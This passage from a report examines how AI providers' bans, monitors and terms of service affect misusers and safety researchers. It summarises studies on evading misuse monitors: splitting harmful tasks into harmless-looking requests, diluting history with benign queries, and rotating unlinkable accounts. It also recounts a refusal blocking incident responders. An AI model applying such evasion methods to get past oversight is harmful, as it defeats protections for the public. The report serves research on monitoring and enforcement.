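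These percentages depend heavily on how patience varies from person to person. If everyone were willing to spend 25 days, two-day accounts would stop all of them, and if everyone were willing to spend 40 days, they would stop nobody. The example also assumes that the novice does no other work on the project while he waits for an account. If he can work on other parts of it, the ban delays him less.

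### How to measure the cost of a new account

Clymer and colleagues propose a "ban evaluation" to measure how much a ban delays misuse. A developer would normally test its safeguards by paying a red team to try to defeat them and recording how long the team's members take to get harmful requests answered. Repeatedly banning the testers would leave them less time to attack the other safeguards and make the results vary more. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their scores.

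The penalty for each ban is based on how long a second red team takes to get a new account despite the provider's identity checks. If this team needs two days on average, each ban in the main test adds two days. Clymer and colleagues assume strict checks, such as a login through the US government's identity service. Without them, the second team might need only minutes, and the penalty would be close to zero.

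The procedure is for a hypothetical developer, and Clymer and colleagues report no measurements from a real one. It also has a weakness that matters for resold access. The testers can't lawfully use stolen cards or other people's documents, which a criminal might prefer, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save.

Clymer and colleagues say that a developer needs to run a ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems too optimistic, because the black market can change while the checks stay the same. They recommend testing the other safeguards continuously after release, and it would make sense to measure the cost of accounts continuously too.

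### Where the model breaks down

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can compensate by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. Developers can do this more easily when they are modeling an amateur working alone over several weeks than when they are modeling resellers or states.

The first problem is that the model includes only time, but a novice with several thousand dollars could buy accounts instead of spending days setting them up. A developer could allow for this by letting the red team buy accounts too.

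Resellers break the assumption that attempts are independent. A reseller's customer doesn't have to replace a banned account himself, so his task in the example still takes 20 days. The reseller pays for the new account but can spread the cost over many customers. One supplier of cheap accounts can therefore make bans less effective against hundreds of people at once.

State agencies are far more patient than novices. If a state's teams were willing to spend 300 days on average, the ten-day delay in the example would make only about 3% of them give up. State agencies can also divide the work among many people, so the loss of one account may not delay the rest of the work.

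Another assumption in the model is that large-scale harm takes at least two weeks of work, but the ShinyHunters affiliates needed only hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. For slower projects, they simulated what would happen if someone published a method that defeated all the safeguards at once. In their example, risk took three months to reach the limit, which left the developer time to respond. A sudden supply of cheap accounts could weaken bans in a similar way, and the provider would again have time to respond only if the misuse was slow.

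The model doesn't include a second provider either. A banned novice can switch to a competitor, and if the competitor's model is just as useful and no better protected, the ban can do no more than make him switch.

The model holds the number of attempts per year fixed, so it leaves out deterrence and, in that respect, probably understates what bans achieve. Someone who gets a ban notice may stop because he worries that the police will come next, even if he could open a new account in five minutes.

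### How soon a provider can catch someone

In the worked example, the provider easily recognises harmful requests, but in practice an attacker can split a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether monitoring a user's whole history would catch this.

The researchers first needed questions hard enough that a misuser would benefit from a strong model. They had a model rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept a question only if several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

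They then split these questions, and ordinary ones that leading models answer freely, into separate requests and tested how well detectors could tell the two sets apart. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Judging single requests | Judging a user's history |
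|---|---|---|
| Small safety model | 0.60 | Not given |
| The same model, trained on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The detector judged each user's history by up to 30 of its most suspicious requests, out of as many as 400. This helped the larger model far more than the small one. But with an AUC of 0.86, the detector would still rate a random harmless user as more suspicious than a random attacker about one time in seven. The harmless users in this test also asked technical questions, which made them harder to clear than people asking for recipes, and a fairly good stand-in for working scientists.

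An attacker can make detection harder by adding harmless requests. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a monitor that looked only at a user's latest requests failed because it no longer saw the harmful ones once enough harmless ones followed. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better, but with enough harmless requests added, the rate of false positives still rose significantly for every detector tested. To catch these attackers, a provider would have to act against more innocent users as well.

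Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a record that users can't dilute with harmless requests. Their system keeps a checklist of the parts needed for various kinds of attack, such as a fake login page and code for sending emails, and ticks off each part that a user obtains. It flags the user once the list for any attack is complete enough. Ticks are never removed, so spreading requests over a long period doesn't help an attacker avoid being flagged. A security teacher who asks for the same parts over a year of lessons might be flagged too.

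A ban can also come too late, when the attacker may no longer need the account. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. When users had split up a harmful task, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 at identifying harmful transcripts. But all 17 monitoring set-ups did poorly at raising their first alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before the task was complete.

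### What happens when attackers change accounts

Brown and colleagues admit that an attacker could weaken their defence by rotating accounts, because it relies on the provider being able to trace all of a user's requests to one person. They point out that opening new accounts takes money and effort, and that switching between them may itself look suspicious. Isak and Dressman also assume the attacker stays with one account.

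Some of the same researchers then tried to remove the assumption. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model examines them together to determine whether they belong to one attack. The monitor compares requests regardless of who sent them, so it can still link an attacker's requests from a new account to their earlier ones.

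In a test of a new monitor, researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic, mostly from coding tools. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that refused something in as many harmless conversations caught 55%. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught more than 80% but also refused more harmless requests. Its lead over the standard monitor narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew, and a real provider may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack.

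The 65.8% figure also somewhat overstates the monitor's effectiveness, because Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused even one harmful request. The attacker could have obtained a lot before that refusal and could continue after it.

If errors occurred at random in 1.47% of conversations, a harmless user with 100 conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, so a provider couldn't reasonably ban people for a single flag. In practice, errors probably fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, and some of them could collect enough flags to lose their accounts.

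Brown and colleagues also had six people attack the monitor for two months, using more than 1,000 user IDs. The monitor was good at catching repeated jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts. That would help against a banned user who returns and reuses old jailbreaks. But safety researchers test models the same way, so the monitor could easily group them with attackers, or with one another.

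Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different harmless piece of software. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the pieces. If nothing links the accounts, the provider cannot tell the two cases apart. Sun and colleagues proved that when an attacker can use such accounts and try again after a refusal, no monitor can reliably stop the attack while refusing few legitimate requests for the same pieces.

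They also tested ten policies on 91 hacking tasks, mixed with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of software. Each policy could refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. A policy given perfect information about what each answer contributed could stop every attack, but only by refusing more than a fifth of the harmless requests for the same pieces.

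One of the ten policies adapted the monitor that groups requests across accounts, and it blocked nothing when it kept within the limits. This probably differs from the earlier result because of the harmless traffic. Ordinary coding questions are fairly easy to tell apart from a hacking campaign, whereas Sun and colleagues included people who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Their tasks were artificial, so nobody knows how common such people are on a real service. Monitoring across accounts is likely to work best where few legitimate users do work similar to an attacker's, so it is a poor fit for biology and security research.

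To test whether monitoring can detect illicit distillation, Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, added simulated distillers to real chat records and looked for groups of accounts whose questions changed together. In a final test on 17 weeks of unused data, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. But the distillers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Even Alibaba's thousands of accounts must have been a tiny fraction of all Claude accounts.

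Khilar also simulated harmless customers who used three or ten accounts to test a model on standard mathematics questions. These groups of accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillers did. A university team that splits a large evaluation among several accounts could therefore look like a company copying the model.

The results were better when the provider already knew some of a campaign's accounts. Starting from 30% of them, Khilar's method found nearly all the rest, though only in tests that gave it the campaign's size and ideal alarm settings. This suggests that payment records and other links between accounts could make monitoring much more effective. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that providers need either to link accounts reliably or to make new ones costly to get. Either would also make bans more expensive for attackers in Clymer and colleagues'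 model.

### Evidence from other online services

None of these experiments measured what real people do after a ban. A search found no study comparing misuse before and after an AI provider's bans. A provider could run one by introducing stricter identity checks in randomly chosen countries first, then comparing how many banned users returned there and in the other countries. For now, the closest evidence comes from other online services.

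*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Customers pay a few dollars a month to have these sites flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest sellers, about half of those then operating. They seized another 13 in May 2023.

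More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most. Even a full six weeks at that level would have prevented only about as many attacks as normally happen in one to two and a half weeks. After the second wave, all the seized sites returned, within a median of two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

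A seizure could therefore have an effect even if the seller quickly returned. Similarly, when an AI reseller is banned, some of its customers may go elsewhere or give up, even if it is back the next day. The results apply less well to someone banned from their own account. The attack sites lost visitors partly because customers had to find the new addresses, but a banned ChatGPT user already knows where to find ChatGPT.

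The police also did things that an AI provider can't. They arrested several people and set up fake attack sites that warned visitors they were breaking the law. Warnings had seemed to work before. From December 2017 to June 2018, the British police bought search adverts telling people who looked for such services that using them was illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues describe, attacks on British targets stayed level during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. This is some evidence of deterrence, but the threat was prosecution, which is much more frightening than losing a replaceable account.

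In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether activity moved to other sites after a major one closed. MrDeepfakes, a leading site for fake sexual images of real people, closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images. The researchers followed three other sites for 48 weeks and used posts about other kinds of pornography to predict how many deepfake posts each site would have had without these events, a method called synthetic control.

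After MrDeepfakes closed, deepfake activity on all three sites stayed at or above the predicted level and grew for a prolonged period. However, the rise on one site began before the closure, and the study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the bill. It also can't show that all of the lost activity moved elsewhere, because some MrDeepfakes users may have stopped altogether.

When an image-sharing forum closes, its users still have the software that makes the images. A ban from Claude or ChatGPT takes away the tool itself, and the replacement may be worse, so less of the misuse may move elsewhere. A ban has much less effect when people can keep a copy of the model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face after Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, banned deepfakes of real people.

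Ordinary people also look for ways around restrictions. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Google searches there for "VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location, increased. Searching for a VPN isn't the same as using one. Still, these were mostly people who had done nothing wrong, so evading a restriction is weak evidence of bad intentions, and a provider that treats every returning user as an abuser will ban some people who only wanted to regain access.

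## What suspended researchers report

Providers don't publish how many researchers they ban, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who have posted their ban notices, complained on company forums and, in one case, written to the US Copyright Office. These reports give a good idea of how a ban affects someone's work, but they are much less useful for estimating how often researchers lose access, because people who quickly get an account back, or would rather not admit to losing it, seldom write about it.

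### The first reports

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney, which runs an image generator, did so most often. The 23 authors, who work on AI testing, security, privacy or law, relied on their own and their colleagues' experiences. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers involved, so readers can't tell how many researchers Anthropic suspended or what those researchers had asked Claude to do.

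They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and a member of the group. He and the scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it harder to open a new account. Providers need obstacles like these to keep fraudsters out, but the same obstacles hinder returning researchers just as much.

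Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven AI companies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Anthropic now accepts appeals too, but users in the more recent cases still seem to get little explanation.

Tim Boucher, a trust and safety researcher who specialises in generative AI, told the US Copyright Office about a ban that ended his tests. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, he says he found that a major image generator would make seemingly unlimited nonconsensual nude images, against the company's rules. He feared that people could do the same with uploaded photos of real individuals. The company had no bug bounty, disclosure programme or private contact for such reports, so he published his findings.

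Two weeks later, a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The company immediately suspended Boucher's account, without explanation or a way to appeal. A second journalist then found that the flaw was still there.

The timing suggests the company was reacting to the article, since Boucher had published his own findings two weeks earlier. The article may also have led staff to look at his account for the first time and see that he had broken the rules, which he admits he knew might be a problem. Boucher doesn't name the company, and he was writing in support of a change in the law, so this is only his side of the story. If it is accurate, the company banned the person who had reported the flaw and left others able to exploit it.

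### A ban for taking a television apart

A later case is better documented because the provider admitted its mistake. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account. A security researcher who goes by @log4j had used OpenAI's tools to reverse-engineer his own 2025 Samsung television, taking apart its software to learn how it worked. Two days after he described the project online, OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse". He lost about $500 in credit and the usage resets he had saved. He swore that he had never used OpenAI's models to look for malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits, and had only worked locally on devices he owned.

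That was on 23 October 2026. Three days later, after the open-source programmer Eric S. Raymond attacked the AI companies' safety policies, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied publicly that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering with its coding tool, Codex, and was fixing the problem.

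@log4j waited another eight days. On 3 November, he posted an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" his access and said it had fully restored the account. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

Gogineni's explanation is plausible. Replacing a television's software requires turning its code back into something readable and finding a way past the manufacturer's locks. Someone planning to break into other people's televisions would start the same way, and a classifier can't determine from the requests who owns the television. But if OpenAI knew by 26 October that its system was making this mistake, it could have searched for similar bans and reversed them. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, or how many other people lost accounts for the same reason.

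*Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) reported that other people who had asked Codex to reverse-engineer hardware, or even their own code, had received warnings or had their accounts restricted. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code ran into refusals. 凤凰网 presents Anthropic as moving in the opposite direction to OpenAI, but its evidence is complaints about refusals and a confirmed ban on using Claude Code to copy games. It names nobody who lost a Claude account for reverse engineering.

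A doctoral candidate who studies the security of language models wrote on OpenAI's forum, in the undated post *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, that an automated "cyber abuse" flag had closed the candidate's account. According to the post, a specialist at OpenAI reviewed the research some hours later and wrote that the company had "incorrectly issued a warning on your account", but the account stayed closed and OpenAI stopped replying.

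The candidate blames a software fault that let an automated "final decision" override the human one. OpenAI may instead have taken two separate actions, a warning and a ban, and withdrawn only the warning. An OpenAI support agent replied on the forum, promised to investigate and closed the thread, without confirming that the company had made a mistake.

### Who gets an account back

Well-known people seem to recover their accounts faster. Pliny the Liberator, who has a large following for defeating the safeguards of new models, lost his OpenAI account on 1 April 2025 and got it back the same day. Because he does this openly, his return suggests that OpenAI tolerates some testing that its rules don't clearly allow. Longpre and colleagues had already described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

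Anthropic reversed a ban on another prominent user just as quickly. According to Speak, in *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude*, the company suspended Peter Steinberger on 10 April 2026 for "suspicious activity". Steinberger created OpenClaw, a popular framework for AI agents, and had to test whether it still worked with Claude. He posted the suspension notice on X, and Anthropic restored his account within hours, after the post had spread. *Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Creator From Claude. Then Reinstate Him* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer told him the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw and offered to help. Steinberger is a developer who had joined OpenAI, so his case is only indirect evidence about researchers.

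By contrast, an unknown Claude Pro subscriber was banned by Anthropic a month earlier, on 5 March 2026, according to The Anthropic Verdict, a website hostile to the company. The subscriber appealed the next morning and heard nothing for more than twenty days, apart from a marketing email about Claude's new features. The developer Hugo Daniel writes in *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* that he was paying €220 a month when he learned mid-session, from an error message, that his "organization" had been disabled. He links the ban to an instruction file he was setting up for Claude's coding tool.

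Public accounts of Google banning researchers in 2026 are hard to find. In *April 27, 2026 Another wrongful ban!?* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes being banned a second time. Google had lifted the first ban, which it blamed on a spam flag. The user had waited about three days for a reply and could only guess at the reason for the second. Nothing in the post suggests that this person was testing the model's safety.

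The table brings together the cases for which enough detail is public.

| Who | Provider | Work at the time | Reason given | Account restored | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Southen, artist | Midjourney | Testing for copied images | None | Unclear, as Midjourney suspended him repeatedly | None reported |
| Tim Boucher, safety researcher | Unnamed image generator | Publishing a flaw that produced nude images | None | Not by the time he wrote to the Copyright Office | None reported |
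| Pliny the Liberator, jailbreaker | OpenAI | Publishing jailbreaks | Unclear | Same day | Unclear |
| Doctoral candidate in AI security | OpenAI | Studying how models' behaviour changes | "Cyber abuse" | Not after several days | Withdrew a warning, according to the candidate, and promised to investigate |
| @log4j, security researcher | OpenAI | Reverse-engineering his television | "Cyber abuse" | After 11 days | Admitted the mistake and apologised |
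| Peter Steinberger, developer | Anthropic | Maintaining OpenClaw | "Suspicious activity" | Within hours | Denied banning anyone for using OpenClaw |
| Unnamed subscriber | Anthropic | Unknown | No meaningful explanation | Not after more than 20 days | None reported |
| Antigravity user | Google | Unknown | Unknown | Not after about three days | None reported |

The table probably overstates the contrast between famous and unknown users. If Anthropic bans an unknown researcher by mistake and restores her account that afternoon, she has little reason to write about it, so the unknown people who do post have mostly had the worst experiences. Anthropic also overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and very few of those can have been the subject of a popular post. Still, a public complaint can reach an engineer who can fix the problem, while an appeal form may not.

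Publicity can also come before a ban. Boucher lost his account after a journalist wrote about his findings, and @log4j lost his two days after posting about his television. The timing of @log4j's ban may be a coincidence, since 凤凰网 reports that his requests had set off OpenAI's automated controls. But researchers who believe, rightly or wrongly, that publishing attracts enforcement have a reason to keep quiet about flaws.

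Readers also can't check what most of these people were doing, because the conversations are private. Real scientists may break the rules too, as did the biologists Anthropic banned after they hid their locations. @log4j's version of events is much more credible than most because OpenAI apologized. In most other cases, the provider hasn't publicly confirmed or disputed what the user said.

### What a ban costs a study

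The most immediate loss is the account's contents. The doctoral candidate lost access to prepaid credit and to more than two years of conversations, which covered research data, debugging work, personal matters and medical screenings. A researcher who runs tests through the API and saves every answer on her own computer would lose much less. People who work in the chat window risk losing more because the provider may hold the only copy of their results.

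A ban over one experiment can stop unrelated ones because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, researchers use the same accounts for much of their other work. Someone who loses access over a jailbreak test may also have to drop a study of translation errors, for example. That gives researchers a reason to avoid risky tests even when they think a ban is unlikely.

Boucher couldn't finish his project because he couldn't check whether the company had fixed the flaw. He believed that opening a second account might make him liable under US copyright law for getting around the suspension. A journalist ran the check instead, but a study that depends on repeated measurements by the same person would have a gap.

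Bans are probably a minor cause of unrepeatable results compared with how quickly companies retire models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun a study that had used 15 models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the models were no longer available, so nobody could repeat the original study. A researcher who regained her account after a two-month appeal could find that the model she had been testing was no longer available.

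The same audit led the researchers to withdraw one finding. Some models had seemed inaccessible, but the original evidence couldn't show whether the model, the provider or the researchers' own software had failed. Red-teamers can have a similar problem. Longpre and colleagues note that when a closed system blocks a request, an outsider often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer or the app cut the answer off.

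A researcher would notice an outright ban, but milder enforcement could distort results without the researcher knowing. GPT-6 Astra refuses more requests from flagged users, and red-teamers are likely to be flagged. Suppose the model answers 10% of a set of dangerous questions for an ordinary user but only 4% for a flagged one. A flagged researcher would report 4%, and readers would conclude that the model was safer than it is for almost everyone else.

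Researchers who lose their accounts may turn to resellers. Because some resellers substitute other models, Zhang and colleagues want conference reviewers to treat undisclosed use of an unofficial service as a threat to reproducibility, much like a dataset of unknown origin. That would protect readers but make things harder for researchers in countries where the official service isn't available. Zhang and colleagues therefore also suggest that co-authors in supported countries run the official queries for them.

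### Tests that researchers never run

Counts of bans don't include the tests that researchers avoid because they fear a ban. Longpre et al. collected observations about this avoidance from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Many researchers wait until someone else has tried a kind of test, then copy its scope. Some choose milder attacks than they otherwise would, such as testing a model's text when its images might be more disturbing. Others tell only close contacts about a flaw, which leaves the public unaware of it and makes the work harder to repeat.

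Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was skewed. It included only people who had chosen to do safety research, so it may have missed the researchers whom the rules deterred most. On the other hand, the group was arguing that companies should promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers, and people who join such a campaign are likely to be more worried than average. The discussions show that self-censorship exists, but they can't be used to estimate how much research it has prevented.

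Boucher wrote that he was now "extremely reluctant" to do similar tests on any platform, even if the company restored his account. His main reason was the risk of legal action, which he hadn't known about when he published.

Some recent papers describe gaps in their own methods. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how the wording of instructions affects the people looking for flaws in a model. The researchers asked several companies for permission to test closed models, received no response and left those models out. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and one family of closed models they had permission to attack.

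The companies didn't answer the request, perhaps because they lacked the staff to deal with it, but they didn't refuse it or ban anyone either. As a result, the paper's readers learn nothing about the companies' models. The researchers' caution is understandable, because their tests produced some usable instructions for causing harm. A provider has good reason to want to know who is doing this kind of work, but ignoring researchers who ask doesn't help it find out.

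Researchers studying medical chatbots may need to test the version that patients use. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) says that results from the API may not match what people see in a browser, where the chatbot can draw on account memory and has its own safety layers. Large-scale testing in a browser tends to run into usage limits, bot detection and terms of service, and a company may close the account or sue. The paper concludes that "no reliable permission pathway exists". Researchers who use the API to stay within the rules may miss dangerous advice that the app gives.

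### When the model refuses instead

A refusal can obstruct legitimate work even if the provider takes no action against the account. In July 2026, attackers broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents carried out the whole intrusion, and the company used AI to work out what they had done. Its log contained more than 17,000 events.

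The investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. According to 凤凰网, the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and any credentials in it, inside the company.

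Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model had powered the attack. Within a week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). The defenders had therefore encountered safeguards that the attacking agents had either avoided or never faced. Hugging Face wrote that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

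No report of the incident mentions a ban, and lifting a suspension wouldn't have helped, because the investigators needed a model that would answer their requests. In other cases refusals and suspensions may be linked, because providers can count repeated risky requests against an account. An investigator who keeps rewording a blocked request during an emergency could also lose access.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical way to think about who suffers more from such restrictions. The paper concerns companies that withhold a model's weights, so it applies to bans and refusals only by analogy. Attackers and defenders who can't get the model both look for a substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that one of its members has found one after t years is:

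1 − e^(−λt)

In the baseline case, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70. After one year, an attacker would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender a 50% chance, so the restriction would hold back the defender more. The result reverses if defenders are faster. Hugging Face found its substitute quickly, but it had its own computers and specialists in running open models. A hospital or a small charity might have taken far longer.

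Commey's model also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a comparable AI model. Restrictions delay these attackers the most, which is the strongest reason to keep blocking some requests even when this also hurts defenders. Commey compares four release policies, ranging from tight control to open release with few restrictions, and each can be the best under some assumptions.

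### Moving to models that nobody can switch off

Some people switch models because they no longer trust a provider to keep their accounts open. Koebler reports that people who reverse-engineer their gadgets are turning to alternatives that can't lock them out, and expects them to move towards models they can run themselves. Longpre and colleagues saw the same preference among red-teamers in 2024. Much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could test them on their own machines without risking an account.

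How much a suspension hinders research depends on what the researcher needs the model for. @log4j and Hugging Face used the model as a tool, so they could replace it with any other that was good enough. Boucher was studying one particular image generator, so he could not switch to another. Finding the same flaw in an open model would not have shown whether the company had fixed the flaw in its own.

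Research on open models is still useful, especially since anyone can repeat it. But if red-teamers choose models to avoid losing their accounts, the closed systems with the most users could get less outside testing than their importance warrants. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers would rather test those systems, because flaws in them immediately affect millions of people. OpenAI's models were among the most studied in 2024, so fear of a ban hadn't driven researchers away from them entirely.

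### How often researchers lose access

No published survey appears to measure how often AI providers suspend researchers, or which researchers they suspend most. The closest studies address other questions. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming, several of them at universities, about how they test models and what working conditions they would like. Even if every interview had covered bans, 17 people would have been too few to give a reliable rate. If none of 17 randomly chosen red-teamers had ever lost an account, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 16%.

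The known cases are only weak evidence of who is most at risk. Many of the recent ones involve security researchers, as expected, since their requests closely resemble an attacker's. But security researchers are also likely to post about a ban and to have followers who will spread the story. A chemist who lost an account while testing a model's safeguards against poisons might prefer not to make it public. Researchers in unsupported countries have even more reason to stay silent, because a public complaint would confirm that they had broken the rules.

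A provider could ask people who appeal a suspension whether they were doing research, and publish the answers. This would give only a partial figure, since it would miss people who never appealed, and some of those who did would lie. Researchers could avoid relying on the provider by running their own survey. If they drew 400 names at random from everyone who had published a red-teaming paper in the past three years, and 5% reported a suspension, the true rate for that group would probably lie between 3% and 7%. They would also need to find people who abandoned a project before publishing anything, since a ban may be the reason they have no paper.

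## What the terms, safe harbours and access programmes allow

AI companies' terms of service usually forbid researchers from testing a model's safeguards and give the company wide freedom to suspend their accounts. The companies' promises not to sue usually cover only people who look for other kinds of flaw. Since 2024, researchers and a bug-bounty company have drafted better protections, but AI companies have adopted only parts of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give extra access to people they select.

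### What the contracts forbid

Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms they collected in November 2025 would prohibit research into how easily users can get past a model's guardrails, even when the researcher is red-teaming. Anthropic's November 2026 policy still bans jailbreaking without prior authorisation and doesn't explain how an outside researcher can get it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid "bypassing any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception for research. OpenAI's agreement with businesses and API customers contains the same ban.

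Some of Anthropic's other rules could restrict careful testers. The company forbids using several accounts to send similar prompts that break its policy, which is how a team might divide a large jailbreak study. It also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", so someone studying how Claude responds to insults might have to argue that the insults were necessary. Anthropic prohibits automated access to the consumer app without its permission, which rules out most large-scale tests of the version that ordinary people use.

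Google's rules were vaguer. Davidson and colleagues found no separate policy for Gemini, only a general one for generative AI with a few specific clauses in each category. Vague rules may give researchers more freedom, but they also let the company decide afterwards what the rules meant.

The terms can also restrict research unrelated to jailbreaks. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security or intelligence uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. Anthropic barred systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and still did a year later. Davidson and colleagues want companies to add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, permitting genuine research under ethical oversight. Anthropic's latest policy has no such general exception, although researchers whose work sets off its safeguards can apply for adjusted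 access.

### Notice and reasons

A researcher who pays for the API has somewhat better protection than one who uses the Claude app, where Anthropic can suspend access without notice. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give API customers written notice of a suspension and to restore access once they have fixed the problem. It doesn't promise to tell them in advance or to explain which rule they broke.

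These terms, dated 17 June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, let Anthropic suspend a customer it "reasonably believes" has broken the rules. The newer Usage Policy, which is part of the same contract, requires only suspicion. A customer suspended on suspicion alone could argue that Anthropic had breached the contract, but would have to do so in private arbitration and could not join a class action.

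Anthropic must give 30 days' notice before ending the contract for a serious breach, and the customer can use that time to fix the breach. It can suspend access without this wait and for any length of time, so a researcher could lose access at once and stay locked out for months while the contract formally still exists. Anthropic accepts no liability for data or profits that an API customer loses because of a suspension. For users of the Claude app, it limits its total liability to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater.

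In practice, a notice may contain very little. Anthropic cut off 60 employees of a company called Belo from Claude with an email that did not identify the rule Belo had broken, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. OpenAI tells users who appeal that it "will work to make things right" but gives no deadline for a decision, according to its usage policies as quoted by ConductAtlas.

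### Promises not to sue

Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith. The promise covers technical weaknesses in its websites and apps, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". It would protect a researcher who finds a bug that exposes other users' chats, but not one who finds that Claude will explain how to make a poison. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address, but has not promised to refrain from suing the people who find them.

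Anthropic seems unlikely to sue someone for reporting a jailbreak, and doing so would embarrass the company. But the researcher has to rely on Anthropic's goodwill, as do researchers who qualify, because Anthropic reserves the sole right to decide who acted in good faith. They also have to keep the flaw secret until Anthropic gives them written notice. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for itself. The promise covers only legal action, so Anthropic could keep it and still close the researcher's account.

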